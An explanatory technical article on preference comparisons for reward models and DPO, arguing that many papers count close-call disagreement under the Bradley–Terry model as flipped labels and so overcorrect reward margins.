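# Label errors and close calls in preference comparisons

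## How the Bradley–Terry model treats close calls, and what a label error is

Preference data are records of comparisons. A rater, usually a paid contractor and sometimes another language model, reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Each record contains the prompt, both responses and the pick, which is the label. Developers of AI systems collect comparisons rather than scores partly because people can find comparisons easier to give. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports that this was true in some domains when contractors judged short clips of simulated robots and Atari games.

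A reward model is a network that turns a prompt and a response into a single number. Developers train it on preference data until the preferred responses tend to score higher than the rejected ones. They then use the scores to improve a language model, either by reinforcement learning or by sampling many responses and keeping the one with the highest score. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In DPO, a response's reward is how much more probable it has become than under a frozen reference copy of the model. Both methods normally use the same statistical model of how labels arise, the Bradley–Terry model.

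Raters often disagree about which response is better. Some of this disagreement comes from slips, which a training method should discount. But raters also disagree when neither response is clearly better, and in those cases a dissenting label is ordinary data. Papers on reward modelling often describe both kinds of label as flipped or corrupted, which makes it hard to tell what a given "error rate" measures.

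### The model and its loss

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. Each response has a reward r, and the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the reward margin, Δ = r(A) − r(B):

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at Δ = 0. Margins are in log-odds, so a margin of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 for the better response, and a margin of 2 means about 7.4 to 1. A pair with a margin near zero is a close call. In the same way, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings estimates how often one beats the other.

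To fit the model, developers look for the rewards that make the recorded labels most probable. With x for the prompt, y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss over n comparisons is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+) - r(x_i,y_i^-)\big)$$

DPO uses this loss too, with a scaled log-ratio of the two models' probabilities in place of r.

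A minority label is a label that favours the response with the lower reward, whatever the reason. The formula fixes how often such labels turn up among raters who make no slips at all. (At a margin of exactly zero neither response is the lower one, so either label can have the name.)

| Reward margin Δ | Probability of a minority label | Loss on a majority label | Loss on a minority label |
|---|---|---|---|
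| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

At a margin of 1, more than a quarter of the labels go to the worse response even if every rater reads carefully and clicks what they mean. Suppose 100 raters compare the same pair and 27 of them choose B. The loss over their labels is lowest at Δ = ln(73/27), which is almost exactly 1, where the formula gives a 27% minority. Without the 27 labels for B, the loss would keep falling as the margin grew, and no finite margin would minimize it.

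Real datasets rarely have 100 labels on a pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note that reward-modelling data typically compare a response with only one other response, once. The network therefore has to combine evidence from similar pairs, and an opposite label on a similar pair has the same role as the 27 dissenting labels. The model still assumes that the reward is a fixed function of prompt and response, and that all the randomness is in the label, which is a coin toss with bias σ(Δ). *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for measuring the uncertainty of reward models, states this assumption explicitly.

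Many papers put an extra constant β into the formula, but its meaning varies. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) multiplies the rewards by β and calls it a rationality constant, so a large β means consistent raters. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) divides the rewards by β, so a large β means noisy raters. In both cases β only sets the unit of reward. Raters who are half as consistent produce exactly the same labels as raters who face margins half as wide. So when a dataset looks noisy under this model, the labels alone don't show whether the raters were less consistent or the pairs were closer.

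### What "wrong" can mean

Suppose a prompt asks why the sky is blue. Response A has a slightly higher reward than response B, and three raters all choose B.

One of the raters found the two explanations about equally good and chose B because of a phrase near the end. The same rater might well choose A if asked again next week. The label is the less likely outcome of a close call, and the Bradley–Terry model already accounts for such outcomes.

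Another rater preferred A but hit the wrong button. The rater might instead have misread the prompt, or answered correctly while the software stored the two responses in the wrong order. Each of these is a label error, because the label does not express the rater's judgment. Of the three raters, only this one would want the label changed.

The remaining rater dislikes technical vocabulary and would choose B every time because it has less. This rater would also choose the plainer answer on most other pairs. The label accurately reports one person's taste, and it looks wrong only when compared with a reward that represents other people's tastes. Stable differences like this (heterogeneity) can produce strong disagreement on a pair that no rater finds close.

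All three appear in the data as a single bit that favours B. The Bradley–Terry formula does not by itself identify the source either, because more than one set of assumptions leads to it. In the derivation that Sun and colleagues give, each response has a fixed utility, each annotator adds a private bias to it, and the annotator then picks whichever total is higher, with no randomness. If the difference between two biases follows a logistic distribution across annotators, the share who prefer A is σ(Δ). Under these assumptions, every dissenter would give the same answer again. Sun and colleagues add that keeping the scores fixed and putting the randomness into the comparison itself gives the same formula. Raters have no lasting tastes under either set of assumptions. In the derivation, the biases are drawn afresh for every prompt and response, so an annotator who leans towards plain language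 on one pair has no tendency to do so on the next.

The same paper uses its terms loosely in the experiments. Sun and colleagues needed imperfect labels for about 40,000 pairs, and used a strong "golden" reward model in place of human annotators. They sensibly assumed that people find similar responses harder to tell apart, so they set the probability of a correct label to σ(βΔ) instead of reversing labels at random. They then describe close pairs as more likely to be "mislabeled", and report that their six values of β, from 0.5 to 10, give "annotation error rates" of 5% to 38%. In the conference version, *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025), the plots have "Annotation Error Rate" on the horizontal axis.

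The formula σ(βΔ) is the Bradley–Terry model with the golden rewards multiplied by β, so all six settings produce exactly the data that the model describes, and none contains a label error in the sense of a slip. A label against the golden model's order can still be called false if that model defines the true order. Sun and colleagues found that reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong in this sense, and that models trained as plain classifiers (which judge each response as a likely winner or loser, without the pairing) lost less performance as the rate rose. This is useful evidence about labels that each carry less information, but not much evidence about how either method would cope with careless raters, who also make slips on obvious pairs.

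Lee and colleagues come closer to separating close calls from label errors. Their benchmark for reinforcement learning from preferences, B-Pref, uses simulated teachers in place of people on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. The simulated teacher first draws a preference from the Bradley–Terry formula and then, with probability ε, reverses it. One version, "Stoc", has only the draw (β = 1, ε = 0). Another, "Mistake", always prefers the better behaviour and then reverses 10% of its answers. But the discussion of the results treats both as sources of error. It says that the learning algorithms often did poorly with teachers who can give "the wrong labels (Mistake and Stoc)", and concludes that they need to be more robust to corrupted labels. The learners in the benchmark fit a Bradley–Terry model, which describes the Stoc teacher exactly but is false for the Mistake teacher. Poor results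 with the Stoc teacher therefore probably reflect too little information in the labels, and the natural remedy would be more comparisons.

Newer papers use similar wording. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), in which annotators say which of two preferences is stronger, simulates uncertain annotators by raising the temperature of a Bradley–Terry model and calls the result label flipping and "structured label corruption". *Preference-Guided Adaptation for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation via Prompt Disagreement* (2026) is about image segmentation and uses a computed overlap score as the true order of two candidates. People contradicted the score on 16% of the hard pairs, and the paper concludes that human error concentrates on near-ties. That conclusion holds if every departure from the score is an error. But the Bradley–Terry model predicts such departures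 close to 50% of the time on a near-tie, so the 16% rate alone doesn't show that the raters were careless.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same conflation. Its section on noisy preferences says that annotators "disagree, make mistakes, and sometimes flip" the labels, then represents all of this by a single flip rate ε, the assumed probability that a label gets reversed after the rater has formed a preference. It recommends values between 0.05 and 0.2. If those values come from disagreement between annotators, the correction counts the close calls twice, once in σ and once in ε. The guide also states that standard DPO treats all labels as ground truth, which is only partly right. When a pair has a single label, nothing in its loss stops the margin from growing, but the loss models that label as a random draw and so already allows for minority labels.

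The clearest measure of how much disagreement the model produces without any errors comes from Aouad and colleagues, who studied how the benefit of optimizing against a reward model depends on the amount of preference data. They used a small language model to generate 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and scored the responses with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. This gave 300 separate pairs per prompt, or 300,000 in all. In the noiseless condition, the response with the higher score always won. In the noisy condition, they drew each label once from the Bradley–Terry formula, using the same scores. The labels differed between the two conditions for 33.6% of the pairs.

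That is about 100,000 minority labels in a dataset with no slips, no inattention and only one set of tastes. The same share would arise if every pair had a margin of 0.68. Someone who compared the two sets of labels without knowing how they arose could easily conclude that a third of the annotations were mistakes. Two raters who both followed the formula perfectly on these pairs would also agree only 55% to 66% of the time, depending on how the margins spread around the average. These bounds follow from the 33.6% alone, since no pair can have a minority probability above one half. Aouad and colleagues describe the minority labels as preference noise rather than errors. The curve of reward against data kept the same shape under the noisy labels, though their formula fitted it slightly less closely, with an R² of 0.951 against 0.992 for their smallest model.

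The 33.6% figure depends on the scale of that reward model's scores. If the scores were multiplied by five, far fewer labels would differ. The figure shows that a rate of this size is possible without errors, but human raters may have more or fewer close calls.

### Noise that fades with the margin, and noise that does not

The idea that one person can judge the same pair differently on different occasions is much older than machine learning. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone (1927) supposed that each thing a person judges produces a value on an inner scale, and that this value varies from one occasion to the next. A seems better than B when its value is higher, and how often that happens depends on the distance between their typical values. Thurstone's model assumes that the variation is normally distributed. Replacing the normal distribution with a Gumbel distribution, which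 is a skewed bell curve, gives the Bradley–Terry model. With suitable rescaling, the two models give almost the same probability of preferring A at any given distance, and in both, the rate of disagreement between occasions falls toward zero as the distance grows.

The same holds for a variant that *RewardUQ* describes, in which the reward itself has a Gaussian error. The error flattens the curve, so more pairs behave like close calls. But for any fixed amount of error, a wide enough margin still reduces the share of minority labels to almost zero.

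Psychophysicists, who measure how well people tell stimuli apart, noticed that real observers never quite reach that point. Someone who has to say which of two lights is brighter will now and then blink, or press the wrong key, and this happens on easy trials as well as hard ones. The usual remedy is a lapse rate, written λ, the probability that the observer answers at random regardless of the difference. Applied to the Bradley–Terry curve, it gives

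$$P(A \succ B) = \tfrac{\lambda}{2} + (1-\lambda)\,\sigma(\Delta)$$

Half of the random answers are right by chance, so a lapse rate of 10% acts like a flip rate ε of 5%. Some authors use "lapse rate" for the smaller figure. If the model has no lapse term, a few lapses on easy trials can flatten the whole fitted curve, because a flatter curve is then the only way to fit them.

Experimental economists faced the same choice in the 1990s, when they fitted theories of risky choice to people's inconsistent answers about gambles. Harless and Camerer (1994) assumed that each person has a true pattern of choices and departs from it with the same probability on every question. Economists call such a departure a tremble, and it is as likely when one gamble is far better as when the two are nearly equal. Hey and Orme (1994) instead added a random error to the difference in value between the gambles,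 which makes errors more common the closer the gambles are in value. Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002) compared the approaches and got the best fit by combining trembles with preferences that vary somewhat from choice to choice. Trembles became less frequent as people gained experience. They can account for someone picking a gamble that is worse in every respect, which varying preferences cannot.

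Early work on reward modelling already included a term of this kind. Christiano and colleagues modified the Bradley–Terry formula by assuming a 10% chance that the human responds uniformly at random. They reasoned that raters have "a constant probability of making an error", which does not shrink to zero as the difference in reward becomes extreme. The working conditions make this plausible. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and the contractors averaged three to five seconds per answer and compared several hundred to several thousand pairs for a task. The argument supports a minimum error rate above zero, but does not by itself justify the 10% figure.

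The assumption also limits how much a single mistaken label can affect the fit. Under the plain formula, a minority label on a pair with a margin of 8 adds 8.0 to the loss, and this amount keeps rising with the margin, so one misplaced click on an obvious pair can outweigh many correct labels. With the 10% term, no label can add more than about 3.0.

The two curves are nearly the same on close calls and separate on obvious pairs. Here are the probabilities of a minority label under the Bradley–Terry model, under a lapse rate of 10% for a rater who otherwise always picks the better response, and under the two together:

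| Reward margin Δ | Bradley–Terry only | 10% lapse rate only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 5% | 29% |
| 2 | 12% | 5% | 16% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 5% | 6.6% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 5% | 5.0% |

At a margin of 1, lapses add two percentage points to a disagreement rate that was already 27%, and detecting them there would take a great many labels. At a margin of 8, they account for nearly all minority labels. As the margin grows, agreement climbs towards 100% on the plain curve but levels off at 95% on the curve with lapses. Two raters who lapse independently agree with each other at most 90.5% of the time.

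Some current work does simulate this kind of noise under an accurate name. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which trains reward models on graded labels, has a condition called random label noise that replaces a label with a uniformly random one, regardless of how close the pair was. Fatigue, misunderstanding or inattention might have this effect.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) applies the distinction to language models that act as judges. Brocai and Becker count a judge's reversal of its own verdict as "expected noise" on a close pair and as a real error on a pair that lies far apart. They had six models compare 200 school texts for readability, showing each pair once in each order, and sorted the pairs by how far apart teachers' comparisons had placed the two texts. GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict both times on 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the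 widest quarter. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 72% and 90%. None of the six models reached 100% on the widest quarter.

Brocai and Becker think this happens because the judges see some pairs as close that the teachers ranked far apart, although it looks like the plateau a lapse rate would produce. If so, the judge is making an ordinary close call on these pairs, which look obvious only because the axis shows the teachers' margin.

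## Why treating close-call disagreement as flipped labels counts the noise twice

A flip rate is useful because it accounts for labels that the Bradley–Terry curve doesn't explain, such as a misplaced click on an obvious pair. But researchers often estimate it from the total disagreement in a dataset, much of which the curve already explains. The same minority labels then count twice, as close calls and as flips, and the fitted margins grow to compensate.

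### How the correction stretches margins

A flip model adds a second stage to the Bradley–Terry model, in which something reverses the label with probability ε. A label for A can come from a rater who preferred A and whose label survived, or from one who preferred B and whose label flipped, so its overall probability is

$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta) + \varepsilon\,\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta)$$

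*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses this model to derive rDPO, a version of DPO that corrects for flipped labels. The abstract describes noisy pairs as "incorrect and ambiguous", but the σ term in the formula already accounts for the ambiguous ones.

Suppose that a dataset contains no flips at all, only Bradley–Terry noise. The share of labels for A is then σ(Δ). A developer who nevertheless assumes a flip rate of ε will end up with a fitted margin Δ̂ that makes q equal to this share:

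$$\sigma(\hat\Delta) = \frac{\sigma(\Delta)-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

At a true margin of 1, 73.1% of the labels favour A. If the developer sets ε to 0.20, the right-hand side is (0.731 − 0.20)/0.60 = 0.885, and the fitted margin is 2.04. At ε = 0.25 it is 3.23. Once ε exceeds 0.269, flips alone should produce more minority labels than the data contain, and no finite margin fits. The same calculation for other margins gives:

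| True margin | Fitted, ε = 0.05 | Fitted, ε = 0.10 | Fitted, ε = 0.20 | Fitted, ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 1.13 | 1.32 | 2.04 | 3.23 |
| 2 | 2.49 | 3.71 | no finite value | no finite value |
| 3 | no finite value | no finite value | no finite value | no finite value |

Near zero, σ(Δ) is roughly 1/2 + Δ/4. Putting this into the equation gives Δ̂ ≈ Δ/(1 − 2ε), so an assumed flip rate of 0.20 multiplies small margins by about 1.67 and a rate of 0.25 doubles them. Larger margins stretch more, and once Δ reaches ln((1 − ε)/ε), no finite Δ̂ solves the equation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends values of ε up to 0.20. At 0.20 the limit is 1.39, so the equation has no solution for any pair on which more than 80% of raters would choose the better response.

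rDPO doesn't fit q directly. With ℓ(Δ) = −log σ(Δ) for the ordinary loss on a label, it uses

$$\mathcal{L}_{\varepsilon} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-\Delta)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

which subtracts part of the loss that the opposite label would have had. Averaged over Bradley–Terry labels, this has its minimum at the same Δ̂, so the stretch is identical. On pairs whose minority share is below ε, the average loss has no minimum and falls without limit as the margin widens. The final margins then depend on when training stops.

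If the flips are real, the developer wants the correction to stretch the margins. Brocai and Becker point out that errors on pairs that lie far apart compress the recovered scale. With a true margin of 1 and a real flip rate of 0.20, only 64% of the labels favour A, and a plain Bradley–Terry fit gives a margin of 0.57. The correction restores it to 1. Close-call noise does not compress the scale, and more comparisons are enough to average it out.

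Conservative DPO (cDPO), another common correction, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, errs in the opposite direction from rDPO. It trains on each label as if it were right with probability 1 − ε. On data without flips, this shrinks a margin of 1 to 0.57 when ε is 0.20. Overestimating ε makes rDPO overconfident and cDPO underconfident, though people describe both methods as robust to noisy labels.

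The first consequence of the stretch for a reward model is poor calibration. With the fitted margin of 2.04, the model predicts that 88.5% of raters will choose A, but only 73% do. The order of the two responses doesn't change, so if every margin grew by the same factor, a method that samples many responses and keeps the highest-scoring one would still choose the same response.

Assuming a flip rate ε when no labels were flipped stretches large reward margins more than small ones, so the margins no longer add up. Suppose A's true reward is 1 higher than B's, and B's is 1 higher than C's, so that A's is 2 higher than C's. With ε at 0.10, fitting the labels on the first two pairs requires margins of 1.32 each, or 2.64 in total, while fitting the labels on A and C requires 3.71. No single set of rewards fits all three pairs, however much data there is. With ε at zero, the true rewards fit perfectly.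 A developer who estimated ε together with the rewards could therefore find out that there were no flips, provided that the comparisons overlap like this. In most reward-modelling data they don't, because each response usually appears in only one comparison.

The stretch matters more when the rewards train a language model. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from a reference model. The best policy under that penalty, which is also the one that DPO aims for, is

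$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

With β = 0.5, a margin of 1 multiplies the odds of the better response by e², or about 7.4. Stretching that margin to 2.04 multiplies the odds by 59, and stretching it to 3.23 multiplies them by about 645. The policy then almost stops producing a response that a quarter of raters prefer. On close calls, where margins are all stretched by nearly the same factor, an assumed ε of 0.20 has the same effect as lowering β from 0.5 to 0.3. Developers who tune β by trial may undo this effect without noticing, but tuning β can't undo the larger stretch on wider margins.

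### From agreement rates to noise rates

The inflated values of ε mostly come from misreading agreement rates. If raters agree on about 73% of pairs, people take the other 27% as the rate of bad labels. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler and colleagues, 2019) had already warned that pairs of similar outputs have no unambiguous ground truth, and that labelers who share an understanding of the task and try to be consistent still disagree a lot.

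Let p be the probability that a rater picks the better response. Two raters agree if they both pick the better one or both pick the worse one, so

$$P(\text{agree}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Agreement of 73% gives p = 0.839. If every pair has the same margin and nobody makes a slip, that margin is about 1.65. If instead every pair is obvious and all disagreement comes from flips, the same equation applies with p = 1 − ε and gives a flip rate of 16%. This is well below the 27% disagreement rate because either of the two labels can cause a disagreement. The agreement rate alone can't show which account is right.

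Real margins vary from pair to pair, so even if nobody makes a slip, 73% agreement is consistent with any average share of minority labels from 16% to 27%. The share reaches 27% only if raters split evenly on 54% of the pairs and are unanimous on the rest. A developer who reads 27% disagreement as 27% minority labels would therefore have the right number only if all the disagreement fell on pairs where neither response is better.

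The most-quoted agreement figures come from a few projects. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports 72% agreement between labelers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that the labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. The two groups may have seen different pairs, but the higher figure for unscreened labelers is some evidence against reading disagreement as carelessness.

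*Safe RLHF* (2023) reports 69.0% agreement when crowdworkers judged only helpfulness and 66.5% when they judged only safety, but 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. Raters who weigh safety against helpfulness differently would produce this drop even if none of them made a labeling mistake.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports 63% as the average agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers on about 320 comparisons, not as the agreement among crowdworkers. Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was poor because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. They had also left out comparisons with the weakest available preference, so the sample lacked some close calls.

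Here is what each figure would imply under the two extreme accounts, treating both raters in a pair as equally consistent:

| Who compared | Agreement | Uniform margin if no errors | Flip rate if no close calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, training labelers | 72.6% | 1.63 | 16% |
| InstructGPT, held-out labelers | 77.3% | 1.90 | 13% |
| Summaries, labelers | 72% | 1.60 | 17% |
| Crowdworkers, helpfulness only | 69.0% | 1.44 | 19% |
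| Crowdworkers, one overall preference | 61.7% | 1.05 | 26% |
| Researchers and crowdworkers | 63% | 1.13 | 25% |

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) treats disagreement as flipped labels. Its section on label noise cites agreement rates of 76% and 73% from earlier work, then models the noise by swapping the chosen and rejected responses. The swap rates reach 30–40% and beyond, much higher than 73% agreement would support even if every disagreement came from a flipped label.

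*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) is the source of the claim, often repeated in later papers, that 20–40% of preference pairs are noisy. It defines a noisy label as one that disagrees with the ground truth, for example an expert's preference. Its human figure, 19–37%, comes from MT-Bench (a set of questions for comparing chatbots), not from Bai or Ouyang. Zheng and colleagues, who built MT-Bench, reported in 2023 that two human judges agreed 81% of the time with ties left out and 63% with ties included. Subtracting these from 100 gives 19 and 37. So the 19–37% figure appears to be plain disagreement between judges, and its upper end includes cases where one judge called a tie and the other didn't.

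In their experiments, Gao and colleagues treat Bradley–Terry randomness itself as noise. They trained a large "gold" reward model to define the correct order and simulated three kinds of noisy rater. One flips labels at random, one adds a Gaussian error to the reward, and the third, the "stochastic" rater, follows the Bradley–Terry formula with the gold margin divided by a temperature γ. They tuned each rater to produce a chosen noise rate. With the stochastic rater, a 20% rate on summaries required γ = 0.9 and a 25% rate required γ = 1.25. On Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, 25% required γ = 0.75 and 30% required γ = 1.06.

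At γ = 1, the stochastic rater is the plain Bradley–Terry model with the gold model's scores. According to these settings, it produces between 20% and 25% "noise" on the summaries and between 25% and 30% on the dialogues. Both rates are within the 20–40% range, with no label errors. This result depends on the gold scores being on the right scale, but Gao and colleagues also assume this when they use the same formula to compute a label's confidence. More than half of their pairs had a confidence below 0.8, which corresponds to a margin under 1.39.

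They also found that the two kinds of noise need different treatment, although the abstract gives one range for both. Dropping low-confidence pairs helped against the stochastic noise but not against random flips, which are as common on obvious pairs as on close ones.

Later papers have increasingly described differences among annotators as mistakes. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) attributes noisy labels to the "inherent cognitive bias among different annotators" and models them as flips at a constant rate. *PORT* (2026) cites *ROPO* for the statement that 20–40% of annotations in common datasets contain "labeling errors".

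*RLTHF* (2025) makes the same assumption. The researchers trained a reward model on the original human labels, reversed the labels it disagreed with (25% in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues and 20% in a set of summaries) and treated the result as ground truth. DPO scored higher with the reversed labels, 55.7 against 51.0 on the dialogues and 60.2 against 59.4 on the summaries. The researchers conclude that the reversals corrected more labels than they spoiled. But a reward model that had learned the true rewards perfectly would also disagree with 25% of labels if the typical margin were 1.1. Replacing each label with the preference that raters are more likely to express makes the data more informative, even if no rater made a mistake.

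### AlpacaFarm's 25%

Another widely used figure, a 25% flip rate, comes from *AlpacaFarm*, in which Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a cheap simulator of human feedback from 13 prompted language models. During training, they reversed the simulated preference at random 25% of the time. This has the same effect as replacing half of the labels with coin tosses, which psychophysicists would call a lapse rate of 50%.

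Dubois and colleagues chose the 25% flip rate to make their simulator reproduce over-optimization, in which a policy's score from the reward model keeps rising while the real quality of its answers falls. This happened with human labels but not with labels from a single GPT-4 prompt. They tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and 25% was the smallest at which over-optimization appeared. That is a reasonable way to tune a simulator, but the 25% was not calculated from human agreement and doesn't estimate how often people mislabel pairs.

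The paper's own measurements suggest that a lower flip rate would have matched people better. It compared single annotations with the majority vote of three others. Human annotators disagreed with the majority 35% of the time. The 13 simulated annotators did so 26% of the time before any flips, because different models and prompts already gave different answers, and 43% of the time with the flips added.

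If every pair had a margin of about 1.05, careful raters would match a three-person majority 66% of the time, the same rate that Dubois and colleagues report for humans. So close calls alone could explain the human variability. The simulator instead flips labels at the same rate on every pair, including pairs on which people rarely disagree.

Other work has adopted 25% as a general setting for label noise. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste and colleagues, 2023) uses it, with 35% as a check. *PLC-DPO* (2026) has "noisy and ambiguous" preferences in its title, but its noise experiments swap the two responses at uniform rates from 5% to 30%. They show how well the method handles flipped labels, but not how well it would handle more ambiguity.

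### FA-DPO and flip rates that depend on the margin

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) rightly objects to constant flip rates, because the chance of an error should depend on what the rater is looking at. Its method, Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO), keeps the two stages but gives each pair its own flip rate. Raters follow the Bradley–Terry model in the first stage, and outside factors such as distraction or deliberate tampering may reverse the label in the second. Such a reversal is close to the definition of a label error, and the method as described keeps errors separate from close calls.

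FA-DPO estimates the flip rate by logistic regression on the lengths of the responses, their perplexity (how improbable the language model finds the text) and the reward margin. Long or strange text may well cause labeling errors. But the margin already determines disagreement in the first stage, so using it to predict flips in the second allows the model to count close calls as errors.

A flip rate that depends on the margin can account for all the disagreement on close calls. Suppose the data has no flips and raters choose the better response with probability σ(|Δ|). Now suppose instead that labels flip at rate σ(−|Δ|), with Δ still the original margin, and scale up the rewards until the first stage, before any flips, always favours the better response. The better response then gets the label with probability 1 − σ(−|Δ|), which equals σ(|Δ|). A logistic regression with the margin as a feature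 can represent this flip rate, so the same labels fit equally well if there were no flips or if every label for the worse response was a flip. Which of the two the estimate leans towards depends only on the other features and the details of training.

How much a label moves the model also depends on the estimated flip rate. In ordinary DPO, the weight on a label is 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to that label. FA-DPO changes this to

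$$\zeta = \frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p}{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon}\,(1-p)$$

At ε = 0.5 the weight is zero, and above 0.5 the label pushes the model in the opposite direction. Xu and colleagues read a flip rate of 0.5 as "inherent ambiguity" and say that the zero weight filters out low-margin pairs. But in their own two-stage account, an ambiguous pair has p = 0.5 and need not have any flips. Its labels indicate that the margin is near zero, and plain DPO uses them to keep it there. With zero weight, the margin depends entirely on what the network learns from other pairs.

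Two theorems support the method. The first shows that the FA-DPO loss on flipped data has the same minimizer as the ordinary loss on clean data if it uses the right flip rates. The second shows that gradient descent on the flip model converges quickly to the right parameters if the model's preference probabilities already equal the true ones. Its proof also requires |1 − 2p| to stay above some positive constant, which rules out exact close calls. The algorithm starts with neither the right flip rates nor the true preferences, so Xu and colleagues alternate between estimating the two after a warm-up. Without the warm-up, accuracy in one comparison fell from about 98% to 77–85%.

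In the experiments, the researchers flipped some of the labels themselves. The results below are for Pythia-1B, a small model, on UltraFeedback, a dataset whose preferences come from ratings by AI systems. Accuracy is the share of test pairs put in the right order. The win rate is how often another language model, acting as judge, picks the trained model's response over one from the same model before preference training.

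| Inserted flips | Accuracy: DPO | rDPO | FA-DPO | Win rate: DPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68% | 70% | 73% | 67% | 66% | 67% |
| 20% | 59% | 62% | 70% | 56% | 55% | 67% |
| 40% | 52% | 48% | 71% | 64% | 58% | 70% |

With Llama-3.1-8B and 40% flips, FA-DPO reached 79% accuracy against 65% for DPO. This large gain shows that a learned flip model can undo flips that follow a pattern, but the pattern here was easy. The researchers gave each pair a flip score from a randomly initialized logistic model and reversed the label whenever the score passed 0.8, so chance played no part once the scores were fixed. A distracted rater's errors would be much harder to predict. Although FA-DPO had only length features in these runs, its predicted flip rates correlated at 0.94 with the researchers' flip scores, according to a plot by Xu and colleagues. That would explain why its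 accuracy was no worse at 40% flips than at 20%.

The runs also provide little evidence about close calls. Before inserting flips, Xu and colleagues removed UltraFeedback pairs whose scores differed by 0.5 or less, which left about 42,400 of 61,100 training pairs. They also removed such pairs from every test. Only the run without inserted flips resembles ordinary data, since it keeps the close pairs in training and gives FA-DPO all its features. In that run, FA-DPO was five points more accurate than DPO on the filtered test set but did not improve the win rate.

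### Where a separate flip term is justified

Removing close calls first reduces the double counting. If the remaining pairs have wide enough margins, nearly all of their minority labels are errors or differences of taste, and the flip term accounts for disagreement that the curve doesn't. Xu and colleagues were in roughly this position in their runs with inserted flips. But dropping only the nearest ties isn't enough. Careful raters still give 18% minority labels at a margin of 1.5, so a developer who then estimates ε from the remaining disagreement will still overestimate it.

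Majority votes help for a similar reason. At a margin of 1, a single rater gives the minority label 27% of the time, a majority of three raters 18% of the time, and a majority of five 12%. This makes it easier to distinguish the raters' own variation from a flip that happens after the vote, such as a recording fault in the merged file. But when the margin is 0, a majority vote is as random as a single rater's label.

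Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If all the disagreement came from exact ties, where each person picks at random, majority voting would not raise agreement, so ties can't account for all of it. If researchers were as consistent as labelers, agreement would be expected to rise to 78% whether every pair had the same moderate margin or labels were flipped at a constant rate, so this result can't distinguish between the two.

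A more basic objection is that the logistic curve may be wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, calls the Bradley–Terry model a "local approximation to a complex feedback process" and lists fatigue, task instructions and disagreement about values among the factors the model omits. If real agreement levels off below 100%, a model without a flip or lapse term will understate the margins.

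Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, with the share of correct predictions closely following the logistic curve as the score difference grew. This supports using the curve to summarize the data. It is weaker evidence against flips than it may seem, because a network trained with the Bradley–Terry loss can compress its scores until they match the observed shares, even if flipped labels helped produce those shares.

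The objection justifies having a flip term but not taking its size from agreement rates. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses a sensible formula but gives a mistaken reason for it. Its model of how language models choose between items adds a fair coin toss with probability α, on the grounds that hard choices are a toss-up. But the Bradley–Terry part of the model already makes hard choices a toss-up, so the effect of α is to add coin tosses to easy choices at the same rate.

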